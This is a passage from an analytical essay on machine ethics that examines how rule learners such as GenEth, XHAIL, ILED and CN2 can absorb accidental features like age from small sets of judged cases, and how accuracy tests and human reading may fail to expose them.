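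More cases would repair both disjuncts, though perhaps slowly. If the ethicist entered the parked-car case with the verdict "take control", disjunct 5 would cover the swapped version, so the program would have to add a bound on collision to that disjunct. The collision disjunct would then have a case that no other duty explains. If the ethicist entered the swerving-driver case with the verdict "leave the driver in control", the program would have to add a bound on harm to disjunct 1, but it would only need to raise that bound to −3. A swerve that prevented a less serious injury, a difference of two points on harm, would still produce a two-way preference until somebody judged that case too.

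### How an accidental feature could get in

The ethicist chose everything in the driving vocabulary, so all of it is at least a plausible moral consideration. But an accidental feature could still enter at two points in GenEth's dialogue with the ethicist.

When a case introduces a new feature, GenEth uses the verdict in that case to decide whether the feature counts as good or bad. If the feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. If it is absent from the better action or present in the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to minimise it.

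In an example from the 2013 paper, GenEth first infers the wrong duty. A system reminds a patient to take a drug that would make them a little more comfortable, but the patient does not want to take it. The right action is not to notify the supervisor. The user enters benefit as the feature, and because it is absent from the right action, GenEth infers a duty to *minimise* benefit. It prompts the user to confirm this, and the user refuses. GenEth then assumes a duty to maximise benefit, but this fails another check, which requires the better action to do better on at least one duty. GenEth prompts the user for another feature that makes not notifying preferable, and the user adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

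The driving cases raise the same difficulty. The hospital case introduces the speed limit as a feature, and the right action there is to let the driver break it. Under GenEth's stated rule, this implies a duty to minimise staying within the speed limit. Case 1 introduces staying in lane, but both actions score −1 on it, so the rule implies both a duty to maximise it and a duty to minimise it. Anderson and Anderson report only that GenEth generated duties to maximise these features. The ethicist presumably decided from general knowledge that they should be maximised.

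This safeguard works when the user already knows which direction makes sense. Nobody would agree, for example, that a medical system should minimise benefit. But the user may have no firm view about an accidental feature. The first verdict then sets the direction, so the case that introduces the feature can never count against it. Worse, the feature can satisfy the check that the preferred action does better on some duty, and then GenEth will not prompt the user for the consideration that matters.

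An accidental correlation can also enter during the repair of a contradiction between two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts. Any new feature or wider scale that separates the two cases will remove the contradiction, whether or not it explains the verdicts.

Anderson and Anderson show two such repairs in the medication example. In one, a patient refuses a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the right action is to notify the supervisor. This case has the same scores as the one where the patient refused a little extra comfort, so the user widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The size of the benefit is a convincing reason for the different verdicts.

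In the other, the drug would bring only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond to the reminder. This time the system should notify the supervisor, although the scores are again the same as for the patient who refused a little extra comfort. The user resolves the contradiction by adding a feature called interaction, which is absent if the system notifies no one. GenEth infers a duty to maximise interaction and learns a new disjunct, Δinteraction ≥ 1, from this one case.

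That description is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. The scores give "do not notify" +1 for respecting the autonomy of a patient who has not expressed any decision. If the user had instead scored the two actions equally on autonomy, the cases would no longer have been identical, and the vocabulary would not have needed a new feature. Adding the feature and changing the score both fit every verdict in the example, but they can lead to different actions when a patient refuses clearly and then stops answering further questions. If the user scores that silence as a lack of interaction, the published disjunct leads the system to notify the supervisor. With the changed score and no new feature, the system could respect the refusal, because the patient has made a decision and only a little comfort is at stake.

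A less careful repair could bring back the age rule. Suppose two patients refuse a drug with a small benefit, and their case descriptions have identical scores. The ethicist would accept the first refusal but notify the supervisor about the second, because the second patient has misunderstood what the drug does. The user entering the cases notices instead that the first patient is 80 and the second is 35, and adds a feature called deference to older patients, which "do not notify" satisfies only in the first case. The two cases no longer contradict each other, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise deference. If an 80-year-old who has also misunderstood the drug refuses it, the new duty counts against notifying the supervisor.

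## Do later systems that learn ethical rules run the same risk?

GenEth's principles cannot state an exception separately, so the program has to add bounds on other duties instead. Several later systems learn rules with explicit exceptions, written in answer set programming. In this form of logic programming, a rule can include a condition such as `not old(X)`, which holds whenever the program cannot show that X is old. A solver then finds the answer sets, which are sets of conclusions consistent with all the facts and rules and supported by them.

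Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, give the example of computers, which are normally fast unless they are old:

`fastmachine(X) :- computer(X), not old(X).`

*Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) uses this format partly because moral rules usually have exceptions too. But its learner, XHAIL, still works from a handful of cases and prefers short rules. For each case judged unethical, XHAIL collects every fact that the case vocabulary can express and uses these facts as the conditions of a rule. It then deletes as many conditions as it can while still classifying every case correctly. A related learner, ILED, takes the cases in small batches and adds a condition back when a new case contradicts the current rule.

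### A chatbot that makes health claims

*Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) uses ILED to teach a customer-service chatbot not to call a product healthy without scientific support. A trainer enters five answers and a judgment of each. The vocabulary has one feature for whether the answer makes a claim and another for whether a verified certificate supports it, and both can be negated. The last column shows how the rule developed.

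| Case | Product for | Claim? | Certificate? | Verdict | An answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hair removal | yes | no | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | weight loss | yes | no | unethical | no change |
| 3 | weight loss | no | yes | acceptable | it has no certificate |
| 4 | weight loss | yes | yes | acceptable | no change |
| 5 | hair removal | no | no | acceptable | it has no certificate and makes a claim |

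The final rule is:

`unethical(X) :- answer(X), notverifiedcertificate(X), claim(X).`

After the third case, "it makes a claim" would have fitted the verdicts as well as "it has no certificate", and the two rules are equally long. Case 4 then rules out the first rule, and case 5 rules out the second. No other rule fits all five cases without being longer than the learned one. The cases include every combination of the two features, so any rule that fits them must give the same verdict as the learned one on every answer the vocabulary can describe.

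This is easy with two yes/no features, which have only four combinations, but ten features would have 1,024. Even one extra feature could have led the system to an accidental rule here. The trainer entered both unethical answers first, so if the vocabulary had included each answer's position in the training session, the single condition "it was one of the first two" would have fitted all five verdicts.

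Case 5 also changes the learned rule only because the trainer listed `notverifiedcertificate` in it. The background knowledge lets the program infer this fact only for an answer that makes a claim, and the answer in case 5 makes none. Without that entry, the program would have kept the shorter rule from case 3, which would have given the right verdict wherever the program inferred `notverifiedcertificate` itself.

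The chatbot's other rules make its mistakes harder to notice. Dyoub and colleagues add a rule that an answer is ethical if the program cannot show that it is unethical. If the program has learned only a rule about unsupported claims, it classifies an answer that insults the customer as ethical.

### Rules that the cases leave open

The 2019 article by Dyoub and colleagues has a less complete set of cases. It describes a system that monitors human employees in customer service, and the training example is about honesty. A customer asks about a product, and the employee calls it environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. The article treats it as unethical to attract customers with slogans that are both sensitive and irrelevant.

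XHAIL received this answer and four placeholders with names such as `xxx`. The three unethical answers all use a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant. The two acceptable ones use no such slogan and are relevant. The published rule is:

`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

A shorter rule fits the same five verdicts, because either the condition about slogans or the one about relevance is enough on its own. Suppose a customer asks which detergent does the least harm to rivers, and the employee truthfully says that one is environmentally friendly. The published rule allows this answer because the slogan is relevant, but a rule against all sensitive slogans would forbid it. If the employee instead makes a harmless remark about the weather, the published rule allows that too, but a rule against all irrelevant answers would forbid it.

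The published rule is closer to the norm that the article describes than either shorter rule. It is also surprising, since Dyoub and colleagues state that XHAIL prefers hypotheses with fewer literals. They do not explain why it kept both conditions. The five verdicts give no reason to keep both, but they would have if they had also included an acceptable answer with a relevant slogan and another with an irrelevant plain remark.

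The same article reports two more learned rules. One prohibits giving a client information about another client without authorisation, and the other prohibits criticising a competitor to a customer, even truthfully. The article does not include the examples these rules were learned from, so readers cannot check whether shorter rules would have fitted those examples.

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, ILED learns from six judged answers, including the message that a customer will become fat without the company's product. After four cases, it has two rules, which classify an answer as unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or if it spreads a false belief.

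Both answers that spread a false belief also exploit the customer's emotions, so the cases cannot show whether a falsehood is unethical when it doesn't exploit emotions. ILED's rule prohibits such a falsehood, while a longer rule requiring both a false belief and emotional exploitation would not. The shorter rule is probably right here.

The vocabulary causes a different problem. The article says that appealing to emotions can be acceptable, but that evoking fear, rage or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. The case vocabulary has only one feature for exploiting emotions, and the trainer accepts an answer that has this feature but spreads no false belief. The learned rules would therefore allow an employee to frighten a customer into buying something, as long as the employee made no false claims and had evidence for the claims made.

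### When a learner keeps its first guess

An incremental learner may never remove a condition that it chose by chance in an early case. Wang and colleagues explain ILED with two users of a chatbot. Alice is sad and wants to die, and the right response is to restrain her. From this case, XHAIL returns a rule to restrain anyone who is sad, although a rule to restrain anyone who wants to die would be equally short. (A rule with no conditions would be shorter still, so the example illustrates the method rather than a strict search for the shortest rule.)

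The second user, Bob, is sad and has lost his job, and the right response is to encourage him. The rule about sadness would now restrain Bob, so ILED adds the other condition:

`restrain(X) :- sad(X), want_to_die(X).`

A shorter rule without `sad` fits both cases. The two rules give different results for a teenager who writes that they want to die but does not mention being sad. The longer rule includes `sad` only because Alice happened to be sad as well, so it would not tell the chatbot to restrain this teenager. This is the clearest published example here of a coincidence that stays in a learned rule, though it is a teaching example, not an experimental result.

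If XHAIL had learned from both cases together, its preference for fewer literals would have led it to the rule about wanting to die. Dyoub and colleagues planned to replace XHAIL with an incremental learner because XHAIL has to relearn from the whole set whenever someone adds a case, and it becomes much slower as the set grows. *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (Lisi, 2020) also takes examples from preliminary tests of a couple of learners on customer-service ethics. For a small set of moral cases, speed matters little, and relearning from all of them prevents the order of the cases from making an early mistake permanent.

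Wang and colleagues' own experiment does not separate the two features either. It uses a single message, in which a teenager is sad and wants to die, and several pieces of conflicting advice about how to respond. Their learner, a modified version of ILED, scores each rule by the number of cases that support it minus the number that conflict with it. It kept this rule:

`decision(restraint,X) :- want_to_die(X), input(X).`

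A rule about sadness would have fitted just as well, because every case contains the same message. Wang and colleagues check the learned rule against Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The learned rule passes, but so would a rule to restrain everyone who is sad, which would lead the chatbot to discourage a sad teenager from phoning a friend.

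They also tested the learner on unseen data, but that data came from videos of people meeting, moving or fighting. Its accuracy score, out of a maximum of 1, fell from 0.933 to 0.664 as the share of inconsistent labels rose from 0.1% to 1%. These results show how the learner handles contradictory labels, but they cannot show whether it chose the right moral feature.

The way the learner handles contradictions creates another risk. GenEth has the user resolve a contradiction, whereas Wang and colleagues' learner discards the side with the lower score. Discarding it makes sense if someone has entered malicious advice, as in their experiment. But if both verdicts are right and the vocabulary lacks the feature that explains why they differ, the learner discards the evidence that a feature is missing.

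### A coincidence as an exception

An accidental feature can enter a rule as a secondary condition. In this constructed example, ten informed patients refuse treatment, and the ethicists accept nine of the refusals. They challenge the tenth because the patient is infectious and lives in a care home, where other residents could catch the disease. Neither fact alone is enough for a challenge, since the ethicists accept the refusals of one infectious patient who lives at home and one care home resident who is not infectious. They also challenge the refusals of several uninformed patients, who are all under 80, live at home and are not infectious.

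The tenth patient happens to be the only one over 80. If the vocabulary includes all of these features, this rule fits every verdict:

`accept(P) :- informed(P), not over_80(P).`

It has three literals. The ethicists' standard needs two rules, which together accept an informed refusal unless the patient is both infectious and in a care home:

`accept(P) :- informed(P), not infectious(P).`

`accept(P) :- informed(P), not care_home(P).`

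These have six literals in total, so a learner that minimises literals would return the rule about age. That rule's main condition is correct, and the coincidence affects only its exception. A doctor who followed the rule would challenge an informed 85-year-old who refused a knee operation and accept the refusal of an infectious 60-year-old in a care home.

Uncommon traits are especially likely to become exceptions of this kind because they coincide more easily with uncommon verdicts. With ten independent irrelevant traits, the chance that at least one would work as the exception here is about 33% if each occurs in 10% of patients, but only 1% if each occurs in half of them.

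More ordinary cases correct the mistake slowly. The system keeps the age exception until the ethicists accept an informed refusal from someone over 80, or challenge one from a younger patient who is infectious and lives in a care home. If one informed patient in ten is over 80, the ethicists would have to judge an average of ten more informed patients to reach one over 80.

A published exception appears in Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*. A resident of a care home asks a robot called Hal to take insulin from another resident, and a human teacher tells Hal whether this would be ethical. XHAIL learns from six invented situations. In three of them Hal knows that the owner of the insulin is not diabetic, and taking it is acceptable. In the other three Hal lacks this information, and taking it is unethical. In a simplified form, the learned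 rule is:

`unethical(take_insulin_from(P)) :- not notdiabetic(P).`

This makes it unethical to take someone's insulin unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic. The double negative is useful because Hal leaves the insulin alone when the information is missing. If the feature were `diabetic` and the rule were "unethical if the owner is diabetic", Hal would take insulin from anyone whose condition was unknown.

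XHAIL could not have chosen a different exception, because diabetes is the only feature in the vocabulary. The situations do not record whether the owner consented. Suppose the teacher had let Hal take the insulin in three situations because the owners had agreed to give it away, and those owners also happened not to be diabetic. XHAIL would have returned the same rule, and Hal would later take insulin from a non-diabetic person who had refused.

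In the article's other example, residents ask to leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. XHAIL again learns from six situations, now with two features, and returns the rule that it is unethical if the resident has tested positive and is going out. A rule that used only the positive test would have matched five of the six verdicts. It would have failed on the resident who has tested positive but stays in, so the rule kept its second condition because the teacher included that situation.

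### Driving rules tested in new situations

None of these vocabularies includes a person's age or the order in which options appear, so none of the learners could have learned a rule about either. The customer-service and care-robot articles report no tests on judged cases outside the training set. Their examples show that more than one rule can fit the training cases, but not that a deployed system has made a moral mistake as a result.

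*Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values* (Veronese, Meli and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured error from simulated driving. The researchers started with a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good outcomes. The training gave pedestrians' safety priority over both passengers' safety and reaching the destination. The researchers then used ILASP to find short rules that explain the policy's behaviour, so the labels came from the policy's actions and not from ethicists.

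They ran the trained policy about 36,000 times and generated about 4,000 examples from those runs. The features give the direction and distance of pedestrians, obstacles and the goal. From about 300 candidate rules, ILASP returned three, which cover about 70% of the examples:

- Move fast in a direction if the goal is more than one cell away in that direction and a pedestrian is more than two cells away in it.
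- Move slowly if the goal is less than two cells away and a pedestrian in the same direction is at least one cell away.
- Move slowly if the goal is more than two cells away and some distance in that direction is free of pedestrians.

The rules do not mention obstacles, although the vocabulary includes them. Veronese and colleagues had a second program drive by these rules in 1,000 random scenarios. It hit an average of 0.33 obstacles per run, while the original policy hit none. The two hit pedestrians about equally often, at 0.07 per run for the rules and 0.077 for the policy. The rules therefore kept the policy's main priority but lost part of its protection for passengers.

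A preference for short rules may be partly why the condition is missing, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The rules left 30% of the examples unexplained, and Veronese and colleagues had to add a default action, moving slowly, for when no rule applied. Some of the collisions happened under that default. The experiment shows that the system failed to learn a relevant feature, but it is weaker evidence that the system learned irrelevant features instead.

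The first rule, however, has a strange condition. Taken literally, it allows the car to move fast only if there is a pedestrian somewhere ahead, so the car would never move fast on an empty road. If two pedestrians are in the same direction, one three cells away and the other only one, the farther pedestrian satisfies the condition and the rule allows the car to move fast towards the nearer one. A person writing a safety rule would require that *no* pedestrian be within two cells.

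Veronese and colleagues note that the second rule also depends on the simulation. Under this rule, the car should move to a goal one cell away even if a pedestrian is standing on it. They consider this harmless because only the car can enter a goal cell in their simulation, but in a real car park a pedestrian could be standing in the space.

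## Would testing or reading a rule expose the coincidence?

Veronese and colleagues found the missing condition about obstacles by counting collisions in new driving scenarios. Moral mistakes are harder to count, because somebody first has to decide which verdicts are right. GenEth's developers therefore compared its answers with those of ethicists.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test is based on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for comparing a machine with a person. An ethicist and the machine each choose an action in the same dilemma, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

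Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and on every question most of the five gave the same answer as GenEth. The project's own ethicist matched it on all 28 questions. The other four differed from it on three, three, four and seven questions, for an agreement rate of 85%.

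Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. A GenEth principle has to reproduce the verdict in every training case, so an ethicist who agreed with it on one of those questions was only confirming a verdict that the project had already entered. Agreement on these questions is evidence that the verdicts were sound, but not that GenEth generalised from them correctly.

If a principle gave the right answer in all 17 training cases and did no better than a coin toss on the 11 new ones, it would average 22.5 correct answers out of 28, or 80%, even if all the ethicists agreed on every case. The overall figure of 88% is therefore weak evidence about new cases. In the text of their article, Anderson and Anderson give a separate result for new cases only for the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all of them. The abstract of their 2018 journal version says the test "verified"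 the principles, which is too strong.

The two new driving questions were also fairly easy. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit. In the other, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle close behind. Neither question involves a conflict between staying in lane and somebody's safety, which is one of the conflicts where the driving principle gives contradictory rankings, placing each action above the other.

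The ethicists disagreed with GenEth most often about patients who refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson attribute this to the sensitivity of the subject. They do not list the new questions about refusals, so readers cannot tell whether any patient faced harm but no loss of benefit, as in the two cases that MedEthEx's training verdicts did not settle.

They also expect that agreement would rise if the questions referred more directly to the relevant features. It probably would, but the test would then be worse at finding gaps in the case vocabulary. An ethicist who reads a full description of a patient is more likely to notice something the vocabulary leaves out than one who reads only about harm, benefit and autonomy.

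An accidental rule could easily pass this kind of test. Suppose the ethicist who tends to picture thoughtful patients as elderly writes 17 training cases and 11 new ones, and the age rule fits all the training cases and 90% of the new ones. The rule would average about 27 correct answers out of 28, or 96%, which is better than GenEth's result. The ethicists taking the test might never think about age, but their verdicts would still match the rule because of how the writer had described the patients. Adding more ethicists would not help, because they would all be answering the same questions.

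In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that comparing answers is not enough to judge whether a machine's behaviour is ethical. They prefer verification, in which designers make the system transparent and have it represent its norms explicitly. GenEth's principles are explicit, so people can check them as well as the answers.

### When researchers know the right rule

To find out how much a good test score reveals about a learned rule, researchers need cases for which they already know the correct rule. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, created such cases by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting six conditions:

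1. The person has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person has no more than 3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is staying there, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

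A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them describing eligible people. It made each ineligible person fail one chosen condition and filled in the rest at random, so most of them failed several. Each case had 12 relevant attributes and 52 irrelevant ones.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks of different sizes, and they classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly. He then kept the other five conditions satisfied and varied only age and sex. Two of the networks treated people as eligible even at very low ages. The third, which had been the least accurate on the new cases, took some account of age, but its age thresholds were far too low and were 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. All three ignored the condition about distance.

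The networks could ignore two conditions and still classify most cases correctly because somebody who failed one of them had usually failed another as well. Bench-Capon calculated that a program that checked only four conditions would misclassify about 25 cases in 2,400, for an accuracy of almost 99%. When he tested the networks on cases where each ineligible person failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

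By the same calculation, only about one case in 96 contradicts the four-condition rule, so a set of 20 cases has an 81% chance of containing no contradiction. A minimal-hypothesis learner that must fit every case would then not need to add the other two conditions.

Real claimants might be harder to classify than the ordinary test cases. Bench-Capon suggests that people usually claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so ineligible claimants would tend to fail one or two conditions, and by a small margin. If so, the networks' 99% accuracy in the ordinary test would overstate how well they would do in practice.

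### A rule learner and a false rule about age

Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, tried the same problem with CN2, a program that learns readable rules. CN2 looks for one good rule at a time, setting aside the cases each rule covers before looking for the next. It does not search for the smallest set of rules, so it is not a strict minimal-hypothesis learner. The researchers who ran the experiment did not know the six conditions.

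CN2 learned from 70% of the 2,400 cases and returned six rules, each of which gives a reason to refuse the benefit:

- capital above 2,900
- age 59 or under
- absent from the UK
- not the patient's spouse
- no contributions in two particular years
- age over 89

These rules classified 99% of the remaining cases correctly. But the last rule is false, because the benefit has no upper age limit. CN2 also learned neither of the rules about distance, and it found only one of the ten pairs of missing contributions that make a person ineligible.

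In this published run, a rule learner returned an accidental rule about age. Unlike in the constructed patient example, the benefit is fictional, the verdicts are legal, and age is partly relevant to them. But nothing in the six conditions disqualifies a 90-year-old.

The test could not expose the rule because it included very few eligible people over 89. The published accuracy of 99% on 720 test cases means about seven errors, so there can have been only about seven such people. The training and test data came from the same 2,400 cases, so whatever made these people rare in one made them rare in the other.

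The second rule has a less obvious fault. It uses a pension age of 60 for everyone, so a 62-year-old man would qualify if he met the other conditions. Možina and colleagues explain that every man of about that age in the training data was also ineligible for some other reason. CN2 could therefore fit the cases without considering sex. A single case of a man that age who met all the other conditions but was ineligible would have contradicted the rule.

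Možina and colleagues then had an expert explain seven cases that were difficult for the program, and required the learned rules to use those explanations. They also compared CN2 with HeRo, a program that looks for a minimal set of rules in a logic that allows exceptions.

| | Neural networks | HeRo | CN2 | CN2 with seven explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy in ordinary tests** | about 99% | "very high" | 99% | 99.8% |
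| **Pension age** | ignored or badly wrong | 60 for everyone | 60 for everyone, with a false upper limit | 60 for everyone |
| **Contributions** | learned | missed | one pair of years | roughly right |
| **Spouse, absence and capital** | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| **Distance** | ignored | out-patients only | missed | nearly right |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes these learners. The explanations improved CN2's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they removed the false age limit and added both rules about distance. The final version still had no rule about sex, yet it misclassified only one of the 720 test cases, a man of 84. The test data therefore cannot have contained a man in his early sixties who met all the other conditions.

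A 1% error rate can also hide whom the errors affect. Možina and colleagues warn that such systems would make systematic errors and so discriminate against particular groups. With CN2's six rules, every eligible person over 89 would lose the benefit, even if few applied.

### Testing one condition at a time

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2022), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with newer neural-network software. They also increased the number of training cases to 50,000 to check whether the original networks had just had too little data. For each condition they examined, they built a separate test in which every case satisfied the other five conditions, so a network could do well only if it had learned the one being examined.

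The table gives the range of average accuracies for networks of three sizes. Ineligible people could each fail several conditions in the "ordinary" training data, but failed exactly one each in the "single-failure" data.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
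| 2,400 single-failure cases | 94–96% | 86–91% | 84–86% | 75–86% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 97–99% | 96–97% |

In the age and sex test, 57.5% of the people were ineligible, so a program that refused everybody would have scored higher on it than the networks in the first row. Those networks scored 99% in the ordinary test.

The middle rows show that choosing between two systems by their accuracy on an ordinary test can lead to the wrong choice. The networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases did better on that test than those trained on 2,400 single-failure cases, but they had learned the conditions about age and distance much less well.

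Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person who commits a wrongful act may have to repair the damage, but only if the act is imputable to that person. The researchers described each case with ten yes/no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on a sample covering about a third of them. The networks were right in 97–98% of all possible cases.

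In a separate test of imputability, the networks' accuracy was 91–94%, but a network that ignored this condition completely would have scored 87.5%, because the act was imputable in 87.5% of the test cases. Steging and colleagues report that when the act was *not* imputable, their largest network wrongly found a duty to repair the damage 87.5% of the time. This does not match the network's reported accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 68% in these cases, but even at the lower rate it usually got them wrong.

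Steging and colleagues tested only neural networks, so we cannot infer from their percentages how often a rule learner would make such mistakes. But the ordinary test has the same weakness for every type of learner, because any system that relies on a correlation will do well in a test that preserves it.

The same method works on the six invented patients. The features `informed`, `voluntary` and `over_65` have eight possible combinations, and a test could include one patient with each. The age rule, which was right about all six original patients, would be right about only four of these eight. It would wrongly accept three refusals from patients over 65 and wrongly challenge one from a younger patient.

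But someone has to know what to test. Bench-Capon had written the conditions himself, which is the only reason he could see that his networks had missed two of them. He found that two of the irrelevant attributes appeared to influence the result more than sex did, and a researcher who did not know the law would have had no reason to dismiss them. Ethicists who have given verdicts without stating a complete rule are in a similar position to that researcher.

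### What a reader notices

Readable rules make this problem easier, because a reader can see which features they use. An ethicist who reads `accept(P) :- over_65(P)` knows to vary the patient's age in the next test. With a neural network, the ethicist would have to guess that age might matter or test every feature in turn.

Reading is less helpful when a rule leaves something out. A reader of CN2's six rules might well ask why a pensioner should lose a benefit at 90. But the rule about people under 60 looks sensible, and nothing in it suggests that the threshold should be higher for men. The reader would have to know the law, or compare the rules with it, to notice the omission.

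GenEth's driving principle has omissions of this kind. Anderson and Anderson paraphrase part of it as the idea that staying in one's lane is important, which hardly anyone would dispute. A reader can notice the missing exception for a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian only by applying several parts of the principle to the same case.

The pneumonia project that Caruana and colleagues describe shows how a reader's knowledge can help expose a coincidence. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) explains that any doctor would be surprised by a link between asthma and a lower risk of death, since asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data behind their own model, they concluded that the patients' treatment was the likely reason for the link.

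An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this pattern, because it was a real feature of the hospitals' records. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that if a hospital had used the model without examining it, patients with asthma would have had lower priority for admission.

Doctors could inspect the effect of asthma or age on its own in the later model because it adds up a separate score for each feature. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes two strange patterns in a model of this type trained on pneumonia data. The predicted probability of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and patients over 100 appear to have a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. Two less readable models had also learned to predict a lower risk for very old patients, but the pattern was harder to detect in them.

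The same model's predicted risk also rises quickly after the age of 67. This fits what most people believe about age and illness, so a reader has little reason to question it. The rise might be accurate, or it might partly reflect how hospitals treated people of different ages. *GAM Changer* notes that establishing the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis.

A reader who spots an error may not know how to correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) deals with the asthma pattern by removing asthma's effect from the model, so that it neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. The paper calls this a conservative change, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

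### Which rules do people find plausible?

Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. An accidental rule that agrees with what people already believe may not get the same scrutiny. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish three properties that people often run together when they call a rule interpretable:

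- A rule is *comprehensible* if people can apply it to new cases without making mistakes.
- It is *justifiable* if it fits what they already know.
- It is *plausible* if they are likely to accept it as an explanation.

A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to understand, but nobody who knows anything about the weather would think it justified. Similarly, the rule of accepting a refusal if "accept" is the first option on the list is clear, but an ethicist would reject it immediately.

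Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible, as researchers often assume. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules in four domains from 390 people recruited online. They found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules, and in two domains people slightly preferred longer ones.

They connect this result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Adding a condition to a rule cannot increase the number of cases it covers, but it can make the rule sound more carefully thought out. They also discuss people's insensitivity to sample size. This would matter for small sets of dilemmas, because a reader may find a rule that fits six cases almost as convincing as one that fits six hundred.

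If readers of moral rules react in the same way, the most worrying rules are the ones that mix a relevant condition with an accidental one, such as the rule that accepts refusals from informed patients over 65. A reader might assume that the age condition reflects some further consideration, such as experience of illness, and accept the whole rule because being informed is so obviously relevant.

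This is an inference from the study, which did not test it. The participants were not ethicists, and the experiment measured which rules they found plausible, without asking them to find accidental conditions. The asthma rule is a single example, and people are more likely to publish the errors they catch than the ones they miss. The evidence suggests that readers catch absurd rules more easily than plausible ones, but it does not show how much more easily.

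The difference could be especially large when a correlation comes from the ethicist's own assumptions. If the ethicist who pictures thoughtful patients as elderly also reviews the age rule, the assumption that made the rule fit the cases may also make it seem reasonable. A colleague who has often treated well-informed young patients would be more likely to object.

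## Who decides that a feature is morally irrelevant?

An ethicist who objects to the rule about patients over 65 is making a moral judgment that age is no reason to accept or challenge a refusal. The cases cannot establish this, because `over_65` and `informed` are both just conditions that a patient either meets or does not. Few people would disagree with the ethicist about refusals, but philosophers and doctors disagree about whether age should count when a hospital cannot treat everyone. A program that learned an age rule from ethicists' decisions about whom to treat might have found the reason they used.

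### The dispute over age

The main argument for giving weight to age is that everyone deserves a "fair innings", meaning a normal span of health, such as 70 years. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) describes the feeling that someone who dies before reaching that span has been cheated, while someone who passes it has had more than their fair share. Efficiency often favours younger patients already, because treating them gains more years of life. Williams concludes that fairness would require favouring them even more.

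Grimley Evans (1997), in *The rationing debate*, replies that excluding patients by age treats each one as the average member of their age group. He points out that poorer people also have worse average outcomes, but nobody proposes withholding treatment from them for that reason. He adds that a long life may have been a miserable one, and that if fairness depends on how much happiness people have had, hospitals should turn away the rich and fortunate first.

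Davies (2023) argues in *Healthcare Priorities* that even if fairness concerns whole lives, some people of 34 have already had more welfare and opportunity than some people of 70. He concludes that old age is neither relevant to justice in itself nor a good sign of anything that is. He allows a possible exception for children, because those who die in childhood are always among the worst off.

Defenders of age limits can answer the comparison with poverty by pointing out that everyone who is old now was once young, an argument mentioned in *Systemising triage*, a comparison of national guidelines for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. A rule that favours the young can therefore benefit everyone at some stage of life, unlike a rule that favours the rich. In these guidelines, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society gave priority to younger patients when clinical priority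 was similar, while the Spanish Ministry of Health and a Belgian advisory committee rejected the fair-innings criterion.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) stated that when an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. According to the Library of Congress (2021), Germany's law on autonomous driving includes a similar prohibition and takes account of the commission's findings. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, call the commission's statement difficult to argue against.

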